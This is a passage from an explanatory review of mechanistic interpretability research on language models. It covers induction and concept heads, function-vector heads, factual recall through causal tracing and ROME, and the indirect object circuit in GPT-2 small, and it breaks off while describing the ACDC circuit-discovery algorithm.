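To check their account, Elhage and colleagues ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token that would come next. The weights also supported the account, since both the matching and the copying matrices had strongly positive eigenvalues. The researchers had selected these heads partly for their large K-composition, but that did not guarantee positive eigenvalues, because large eigenvalues could equally have been negative.

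*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that some heads in GPT-2 produce the same behaviour through Q-composition instead. An earlier head attends from the second "by" to the first and copies the first one's position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one to attend to "Google". So two models can both have induction heads but different circuits.

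### Evidence that induction heads matter

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting tokens better as it sees more of the text. They measured this by comparing the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct token, at the 50th and 500th tokens. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise the logit of the token it attends to. In some larger models, they also noticed a few heads that attend this way but lower the logit.

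They studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters and gave six arguments, which differ a great deal in strength.

| Evidence | Where it applies | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when in-context learning improves | Models of every size with more than one layer | Correlational |
| A change to the architecture shifts both together | One- and two-layer models | Causal, but through the architecture |
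| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Small models, with and without MLP blocks | Causal |
| Heads that copy random tokens also do more abstract tasks | A 13-billion-parameter model | Examples |
| The weights explain how the heads copy | Small attention-only models | Mechanistic |
| Small and large models behave alike on these measures | All sizes | Analogy |

The first argument concerns an abrupt change early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before the change, loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower than at the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4, so the correct token typically got about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The gap stayed about that size for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction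 heads, didn't show this change.

The models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* also changed as the account would suggest. The models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. But they became worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This timing fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models may have learned at that moment to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training.

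"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested the link between induction heads and the abrupt improvement in in-context learning by letting each head mix a position's key with the key from the position before. This mixing replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models also improved abruptly, and two-layer models did so earlier than before. This is better evidence than timing alone, although the mixed keys could also help other mechanisms that use the previous token.

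Ablation gave the strongest evidence. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all in-context learning. Removing them from small models with MLP blocks also reduced it, but Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models, because heads and MLP blocks can interact. They did not perform ablations on the full-scale models.

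Later experiments support the view that induction heads help cause copying, but make it less clear which heads belong to the circuit. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences, while ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. But according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five heads that passed the behavioural test for induction accounted for only 60.8% of one model's gain from copying. A wider group of connected heads accounted for nearly all of it, even though its other members had almost no effect when ablated one at a time.

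MLP blocks also contribute to copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that ablating the top induction head in the smallest Pythia model lowered a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the MLP block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. A diagram with one previous-token head and one induction head therefore explains the basic algorithm well, but in most models it leaves out many of the parts that do the copying.

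The number of induction heads also depends on whether the model has another way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component. They copied better than ordinary models but had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Copying a sentence token by token doesn't require any grasp of its meaning. But a model could also copy a whole word or name and then spell it out, and an induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model that Olsson and colleagues studied helped to translate between English, French and German. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues asked whether the same set of heads copies both individual tokens and whole words.

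They used activation patching to find the heads. Suppose a prompt contains the word "waxwing", split into "wax" and "wing", and the model is about to repeat it. The researchers inserted a head's output from this position into a run on a prompt without the word. If this raised the probability of "wing" one step later, the head had probably carried the whole word, because a head that copied only the next token would have raised only the probability of "wax". They called heads that produced large increases concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token alone.

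In four models with around 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and few heads ranked near the top for both. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. With "windowpane" split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to "window", the next token to copy, while concept heads attended to "ane", where the model has information about the complete word.

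Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group by replacing its outputs with averages, and tested the models on lists of words. The results were clearest in Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Repeating English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translating words or giving synonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

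With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. It replaced "my comments to his lines" with "my comments on his lines" and reordered the rest. Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into a shorter expression that does the same thing. These models could evidently still copy the meaning without copying every token. The separation between copying tokens and copying meaning was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and weaker when the experiment used only single-token words.

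A second patching experiment supports the idea that concept heads carry meanings. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". A follow-up paper, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), used the weights of concept heads to transform the model's internal vectors. Sums such as "Athens − Greece + China" then gave the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors.

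Copying therefore looks like at least two mechanisms. Each can work when the other is removed, and they share few of their most important heads. The experiments in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* don't fully establish its claim that the two routes operate independently. They compare attention heads rather than edges, so both routes could rely on the same earlier components. Concept heads also tend to be in earlier layers than token heads, so some token heads could use their output. Patching the edges between them would show whether they do.

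On the inclusive reading, both routes belong to one circuit for repeating English text, because both help determine the next word. They usually promote the same word, but the paraphrases suggest that they can promote different ones, and that the token heads normally ensure an exact copy. Either kind of head could supply "Google" in the iPhone prompt, so copying from the prompt may itself involve more than one mechanism.

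### Heads that carry a task

Sometimes the prompt implies an answer that it doesn't contain, so the model can't copy it. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for example, the model should answer "Cairo". Researchers have found that certain attention heads produce a "function vector" that represents the task, here naming a capital. Adding this vector to the residual stream on a prompt without examples often makes the model perform the task.

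In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the task was no longer clear. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

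In seven models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the other five the two top groups overlapped by 5–15%. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Ablating the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry information about the task. To account for this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations while leaving the top heads of the other kind in place.

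With this precaution, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy on tasks with examples about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads reduced it substantially. But induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that ablating function-vector heads did more damage to tasks with examples, while the damage from ablating induction heads grew as the text got longer.

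Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may implement both mechanisms and attend to more varied positions over time, which would lower their induction scores.

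Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether models need to learn induction copying in order to develop other kinds of in-context learning. They trained a billion-parameter model but left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the training tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% below that of a normally trained model. Yet it still developed function-vector heads, and on 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, it scored 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers removed examples that happened to have the same answer as the question, it outscored the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%.

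These results make it unlikely that the abrupt formation of induction heads is necessary for learning tasks from examples. They don't rule out a smaller contribution, because the altered training left the model with fewer and weaker induction heads rather than none, and the main comparison used only one training run of each kind.

A task can need both a function vector and copying, even if the two kinds of head are distinct. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a test on Gemma 2-2B with the pattern ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time, and adding a function vector raised this to 86%. With the vector still added, ablating nine heads that retrieve the answer from the prompt reduced accuracy to 13%. The vector supplied the rule, but the model still needed the retrieval heads to apply it. On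 this task, the dependence test favours treating the function vector and the retrieval heads as parts of one circuit.

Heads that respond to the same task can also have opposite effects on the answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models examples that followed a hidden rule, with "A" and "B" as the possible answers. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, raised the correct answer relative to the wrong one, and others, called cancellers, lowered it. Ablating the cancellers improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points (at most from 54.6% to 61.4%), although the models weren't very good at the task to begin with.

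Wang also ablated both groups together, which helps to show whether one depends on the other. In the imaginary parallel model from the first section, ablating both heads changes the lead of "Google" by −1, the sum of the separate effects (−3 and +2). In the chained model, ablating both also changes the lead by −1, but the separate effects (−1 and +2) add up to +1. The joint effect differs from the sum because ablating the fact head makes no difference once the copying head is gone.

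Wang's results are closer to the parallel model. In one case, removing the writers reduced the log-probability lead of the correct answer by 0.25, removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. Across six combinations of model and task, the effect of removing both differed from the sum of the separate effects by at most 0.09. That difference is small compared with most of the writers' effects, but in the case where it was largest, the cancellers' effect was only 0.16, so the two groups may partly depend on each other there.

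One group of heads opposed the correct answer on a rule task but supported it when Wang asked the model for antonyms. A head's effect on one answer is therefore a poor guide to what the head computes, and two heads with opposite effects on one prompt may have the same effect on another.

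## Recalling a fact from memory

To complete the prompt "The capital of Poland is", a model has to get "Warsaw" from its weights. Induction heads can't supply the answer because it doesn't appear in the prompt. Researchers usually study this kind of recall with short prompts that give a subject (Poland) and a relation (*capital of*) and leave the model to supply the attribute ("Warsaw").

### Causal tracing

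Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the internal states that carry a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third run they corrupt the subject again, but restore the residual stream at one position and layer to its value in the clean run. The effect of that state is

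effect = *P*(answer, corrupted with one state restored) − *P*(answer, corrupted)

They applied this to 1,000 facts in a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. The large effect at this early site was the new finding. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which was unsurprising because the model predicts the answer from those states.

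MLP blocks seem to contribute more than attention at the earlier site. Restoring their outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state, restoring the residual stream in the lowest layers no longer helped. The early states therefore matter mainly because later MLP blocks process them. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add memorised properties to it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

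To test this on the weights, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, *W*, as a memory that turns a key vector for a subject into a value vector for its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the key *k* from the block's activity at the last subject token and searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

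*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

where *C* is calculated from the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, and *C* limits the damage to other memories. After such edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.8% of test questions, up from 22.2%. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited question is weak evidence that the researchers had found where the model stores the fact.

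### Does tracing show where to edit?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the tracing effect at a layer barely predicts how well an edit to that layer works. If tracing finds the layers that store a fact, edits to those layers should work best. The paper tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Many of the facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that researchers usually edit. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

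ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance in its results probably comes from that layer, and tracing may have little left to predict. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on an artificial task in which the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, as causal tracing does.

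Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any MLP block in the middle range could store any fact equally well, so they could reply that they never tied each fact to one layer. Their conjecture fits the success of edits in many places. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact, that some of them happen to, and that an edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute. They conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing measures which states carry information about the answer during a run, while editing depends on where a change to the weights can alter the answer.

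This seems right, and it means that a successful edit doesn't confirm where a fact is stored. The tracing results themselves are unaffected. Tracing also helped identify which token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

### Three steps from subject to answer

Causal tracing shows where information is, but not how it gets to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in the same version of GPT-2 and in GPT-J. Applied to the prompt about Poland, their account has three steps:

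1. At "Poland", early MLP blocks add many associations, perhaps "Warsaw", "Polish" and "Europe". Geva and colleagues call this enrichment.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, *capital of*, to the last position, "is".
3. Attention heads at "is" attend to "Poland" and extract "Warsaw".

The evidence for the order of the last two steps comes from experiments that block attention. Geva and colleagues set the attention scores between the last position and chosen earlier positions to minus infinity, so that softmax gives those positions zero weight. They did this for every head in a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model normally completed correctly.

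Blocking attention from the last position to the subject reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest effects in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effects in earlier layers. So the last position receives the relation before the subject, regardless of their order in the prompt.

These percentages overstate the effect somewhat, because GPT-like models rely on attention to the first token whatever it is, and the subject is often at the start. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop for the subject was 40% rather than 60%, though both peaks remained. The effect also depends on the size of the window. Blocking attention to the relation in a single layer made no significant difference in GPT-2, perhaps because several layers carry the information.

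"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" studied enrichment by applying the unembedding to the residual stream at the subject's last token and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share of the 50 that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject served as a loose test of knowledge. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%, well above the share at other positions. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP blocks at the subject's last token reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

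For the third step, they checked whether the combined output of a layer's attention heads at the last position ranked the model's eventual answer first. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. The answer's average rank in the subject's representation was about 1,000, so the heads did more than pass on that representation's top token. Blocking attention to either the subject or the other words reduced the 68.2% to about 30%. Attention heads therefore usually extract the answer, but the model can also produce it in other ways.

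### Do the steps hold in newer models?

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that every language model it covers has both of the sites that Meng and colleagues found. It reports a different pattern in LLaVA-style models, which combine a language model with an image encoder. When these have to recall a fact about something in a picture, only the later site is active, so they don't use the early MLP blocks that their underlying language models use for text.

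MLP blocks may not always drive enrichment. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the GPT family and most Llama models, early MLP blocks mattered most. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also mattered, often more than the early MLP blocks.

Their tests don't fully agree. In a small Qwen model, holding the most important attention layer in its corrupted state reduced the causal effect by only 8%, while doing the same to an MLP block reduced it by 84%. Attention did appear important when the researchers deleted the outputs of five consecutive layers, which they consider the more reliable test. But early attention gathers the parts of a name into its last token, so deleting its outputs could prevent the model from recognising the subject even if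 the facts are in MLP blocks.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) ran the most detailed test of enrichment in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They froze the subject's representation after a given layer, so that all later layers received the same vector, and found the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get a correct answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, so enrichment does end fairly early.

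They then searched for the layers that the model needs before that point. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they replaced the other layers' activations with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". Most facts needed several layers, but Llama could skip at least one layer in 33% of cases and Qwen could in 79%. For more than 80% of facts, they also found an alternative set of layers that worked, usually deeper in the model. It isn't known whether the models use these alternatives in normal runs.

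The steps also overlap more than the original account suggests. Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers the finished representation of the subject, but gave the earlier layers representations from the prompt about someone else. Llama then failed in 45% of cases and Qwen in 56%, so other positions must often draw on the subject's representation before its enrichment is complete. Hochman and colleagues think the need for several steps may also explain the mismatch between tracing and editing, since an edit could succeed by changing any step the computation needs, even if the fact is elsewhere.

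Newer work also supports the second step. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell which of five relations a text expressed, using the outputs of attention heads at the last position before the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 91% with the heads' full outputs, but only 65% with the parts that came from the subject's last token. Much of the information about the relation therefore reaches the last position from other words, although classifier accuracy can't show that the model uses it.

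### Adding up partial answers

Geva and colleagues describe the relation as a query that selects one attribute of the subject. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that this kind of selection plays only a small part in Pythia-2.8b. Most of the heads they studied responded to only the subject or only the relation, and raised the scores of many wrong answers along with the right one. The right answer scored highest because it was the only one that all the contributions supported.

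They found this by splitting each attention head's logit attribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. They classed a head as a subject head if the subject part was on average more than ten times the relation part, and as a relation head if the reverse was true. They classed the rest as mixed heads.

Subject heads extract the same attributes whatever the question. For example, one raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. Relation heads raise the scores of many possible answers to the question, such as various countries, and depend little on the subject. Mixed heads do both. MLP blocks at the last position also raise the scores of many possible answers, without favouring the right one.

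The model's output shows traces of this. After the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", its top prediction was "Italy", followed by "Albania", a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and "Rome", which isn't a country.

The following logits for "The capital of Poland is" are invented. The last column gives the probability of "Warsaw" after removing each mechanism, assuming these four words are the only candidates.

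| Mechanism | Warsaw | Polish | London | Budapest | Probability of "Warsaw" without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 56% |
| Relation heads | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 26% |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| MLP blocks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 72% |
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 85% with all four |

No mechanism gives the right answer, "Warsaw", on its own. The subject heads and the mixed heads would each produce "Polish", the relation heads would produce "London", and the MLP blocks would produce "Budapest", but the sum of their outputs favours "Warsaw". Removing any one mechanism makes "Warsaw" less likely, but the model still gives that answer unless the relation heads are removed, in which case it answers "Polish".

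Chughtai and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits. On their capital-city prompts, the loss rose by 67% without the subject heads, 91% without the mixed heads, 206% without the relation heads and 223% without the MLP blocks. The last increase is equivalent to the probability of the right answer falling from about 24% to about 1%. The mechanisms' importance varied by relation. Removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17% on prompts asking for an athlete's sport, and removing the relation heads raised it by only 11% on prompts asking for a food's main nutrient. The whole dataset had just 106 prompts, so these differences are rough.

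The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Geva and colleagues measured the combined output of all the heads in a layer. If subject heads and relation heads in that layer both raise the score of "Warsaw", their sum can rank it first even though no single head selected it. Blocking attention to the relation would then stop the extraction by removing the relation heads' contribution rather than a query. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the question, and all of them dealt with countries.

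### One recall circuit or four?

The wording of *Summing Up The Facts* supports more than one count of the circuits involved in recalling a fact. Chughtai and colleagues call the four mechanisms independent, and speculate that models prefer to solve tasks "via multiple independent circuits". But they also describe enriching a subject and extracting a fact from it as a single circuit. They also group the mechanisms into two clusters, one that depends on the subject and one on the relation.

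Their ablations can't show that the mechanisms are independent. The researchers removed only the direct path from each mechanism to the logits, because later components often compensate when a whole component is removed. This was a sensible precaution, but removing a direct path only subtracts one term from the sum that produces the logits. In the chained model from the first section, removing the copying head completely leaves neither answer ahead, but removing only its direct path leaves "Apple" ahead by 2, as in the parallel model. The test therefore gives the same result whether or not one mechanism reads another's output.

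Patching gives better evidence. Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with their outputs for a different subject. For prompts about sports, the model did no worse on average, so these heads do not seem to depend on the subject. But in the larger Pythia-6.9b, they found a head that attended to the relation's words and still favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they stopped the relation's words from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the right sport, so information about the athlete had evidently moved to those words first. Subject heads and mixed heads read the same enriched subject, so damage to the early MLP blocks would probably affect both.

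A test of joint sufficiency would keep the four mechanisms, ablate everything else and check whether the model still answered correctly. Chughtai and colleagues didn't do this, and they didn't run the model with only one mechanism intact. They did calculate that subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. But they left out several components that lowered this logit, and on the inclusive reading those components belong to the recall circuit too.

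Chughtai and colleagues also give a reason not to treat a suppressing head as a circuit of its own. Suppose that a model needs to raise candidate A, and that two heads add the following to the logits:

head X: +1 for A, +2 for B, −2 for C

head Y: +1 for A, −2 for B, +2 for C

Together the two heads add 2 to A and nothing to B or C. Each head lowers a candidate that the other raises, but only the pair has a clear function. The researchers had hoped to find this arrangement in factual recall but didn't, so it remains a hypothesis about how heads might share work.

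The evidence is best described as one recall circuit that combines two sources of information. On the narrow reading, two circuits is a reasonable count, since finding things associated with Poland and finding names of capitals are different computations. Four is too many, because mixed heads do the work of both subject heads and relation heads, and Chughtai and colleagues admit that the boundary between the classes is somewhat arbitrary. But neither computation can answer the question alone. In the group-composition network, by contrast, one of the two representations could identify the answer by itself, and when a prompt states a false answer, copying and recall can each supply a complete answer.

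## Choosing the right name: the indirect object circuit in GPT-2

After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, but an attention head that only copies names from the prompt could equally well produce "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, chooses between the two names.

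Wang and colleagues built sentences of this kind from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured GPT-2 small's preference as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56 and was positive in 99.3% of sentences. A simple algorithm could choose the right name: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. They argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this.

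### Working back from the answer

To find the heads, the researchers used path patching, which is activation patching limited to chosen routes through the network. They ran the model on a sentence with three different names, took one head's output from that run, and inserted it into the original run only along the direct path from that head to the part under study. The other heads on the way kept their original outputs. The path mattered if this changed the correct name's lead over the other name.

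They began with direct paths to the logits. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 reduced the lead, so these heads supported the right name. Patching two others increased it, so those had been working against the right name. The researchers then looked for heads that influenced the three supporting heads, and continued backwards in this way. They ended with seven groups, listed here roughly in the order in which information passes through them:

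| Group | Heads | Position where they write | Where they mainly attend | What they add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | The position of the earlier "John" |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | First "John" | A record that "John" came before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | A further signal that "John" is repeated, and where |
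| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Final "to" | Second "John" | A signal that directs later heads away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Final "to" | Varies | Copied names, mainly when the name movers are missing |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Final "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |

The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John. The circuit uses all three kinds of composition that Elhage and colleagues described. The previous-token heads affect the keys of the induction heads, the duplicate-token and induction heads affect the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads affect the queries of the name movers.

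The evidence is strongest for the last steps. The name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads copy names in general by applying each head's OV circuit to various names. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers scored 98% on the same test when the sign of their output was reversed.

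The S-inhibition heads don't lower the score of "John" directly. They change where the name movers attend. Wang and colleagues found that they send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first occurred. The researchers patched in outputs from altered sentences to reverse or remove each signal, and the lead was roughly

2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

where *p* is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and *t* is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the wrong one. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured lead was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The larger coefficient belongs to position, which means that the heads communicate mostly by passing a pointer rather than by passing the name itself.

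The induction heads also have an unusual role, because the S-inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John". Copying the word after that "John" would promote "went", which would not help here. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the S-inhibition heads use this output, and they skipped some checks on the early heads for lack of time.

Wang and colleagues tested the overall account with a prediction. If the model discards whichever name is repeated, repeating both names should make it err more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John a third time instead produced no such increase (0.4%). They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the account does predict the difference between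 the two results.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Since most of them matter at only one position in the sentence, Wang and colleagues also counted pairs of a head and a position, and the circuit has 1.1% of these. This percentage excludes the MLP blocks, which they left in place while studying the heads. When they removed every MLP block after the first layer's, the lead fell to −1.1, so the model evidently needs MLP blocks for this task, though the circuit doesn't explain what they do.

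To test a circuit *C*, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three different names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. Let *F*(*C*) be the average lead that remains, and *F*(*M*) the lead of the full model. Wang and colleagues gave the three criteria from the first section an exact form:

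- *Faithfulness*: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
- *Completeness*: |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every set *K* of parts of the circuit.
- *Minimality*: for every part *v* of the circuit, there should be some set *K* of other parts such that, once *K* is gone, removing *v* as well changes *F* considerably.

The circuit's lead was 0.46 below the model's, a shortfall of 13%, so its faithfulness is usually given as 87%.

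The other two criteria deal with redundancy. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and needs only one. A circuit with one route would be perfectly faithful, but it would fail the completeness test. If *K* is that route, removing it from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with no route to the answer, while the model still answers correctly by the other one. A circuit with both routes passes the completeness test and also the minimality test, because each part becomes essential once the other route is removed.

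GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. The researchers added the eight most important of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could not test completeness fully. The circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, which is 87% of the original lead. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their strictest test. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what was missing. Every head passed the minimality test, although some changed the lead by little more than 1%.

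### Heads that lower the right answer

Of this circuit's parts, the negative name movers matter most to the question of competing mechanisms, because they push down the answer the circuit is meant to explain. Faithfulness gives little reason to include them. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one without the negative or backup name movers. The simpler circuit's average lead for the correct name was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's.

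Completeness is a better reason to include the two negative heads in the circuit. The full circuit's lead was 3.13 or 3.27 with one of them removed, depending on the head, but rose to 4.07 with both removed, above the model's 3.56. A circuit without these heads would therefore misrepresent how the model behaves when they are removed.

The experiments don't show that completeness alone required including the negative heads. Path patching had already found them, and the simpler circuit that failed the completeness test also lacked the backup heads. After the removals, the model had a much larger lead than the simpler circuit. If the circuit had lacked only the negative heads, it should have had a larger lead than the model. This suggests that the missing backup heads were mainly responsible for the failure.

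The negative heads also pass the minimality test, because Wang and colleagues measured the size of the change in the lead and ignored its direction. A test that counted only parts that help the right answer would have excluded these heads, so the published circuit follows the inclusive reading partly because Wang and colleagues chose this measure.

How these heads work is also a good reason to treat them as part of the circuit. They attend to the same name as the name movers, and their effect depends on what those heads do. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, the negative heads reduced the lead by less, and one of them increased it. This resembles the chained model from the first section, where the opposing head depends on the copying head. The negative heads lower the score for "Mary", perhaps to guard against overconfident mistakes, but they don't add separate evidence for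 "John". A head that favours "Apple" in the iPhone prompt because the model has memorised the fact would differ in this respect, so this circuit is only a partial precedent for including such a head.

### Removing edges one at a time

Finding this circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC. It needs a set of clean prompts that produce the behaviour and a matching set of corrupted prompts that don't, and it works as follows:

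1. Start with the full graph *G* as the current graph *H*, and go to the output.
2. Take one edge that leads into the current node, and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
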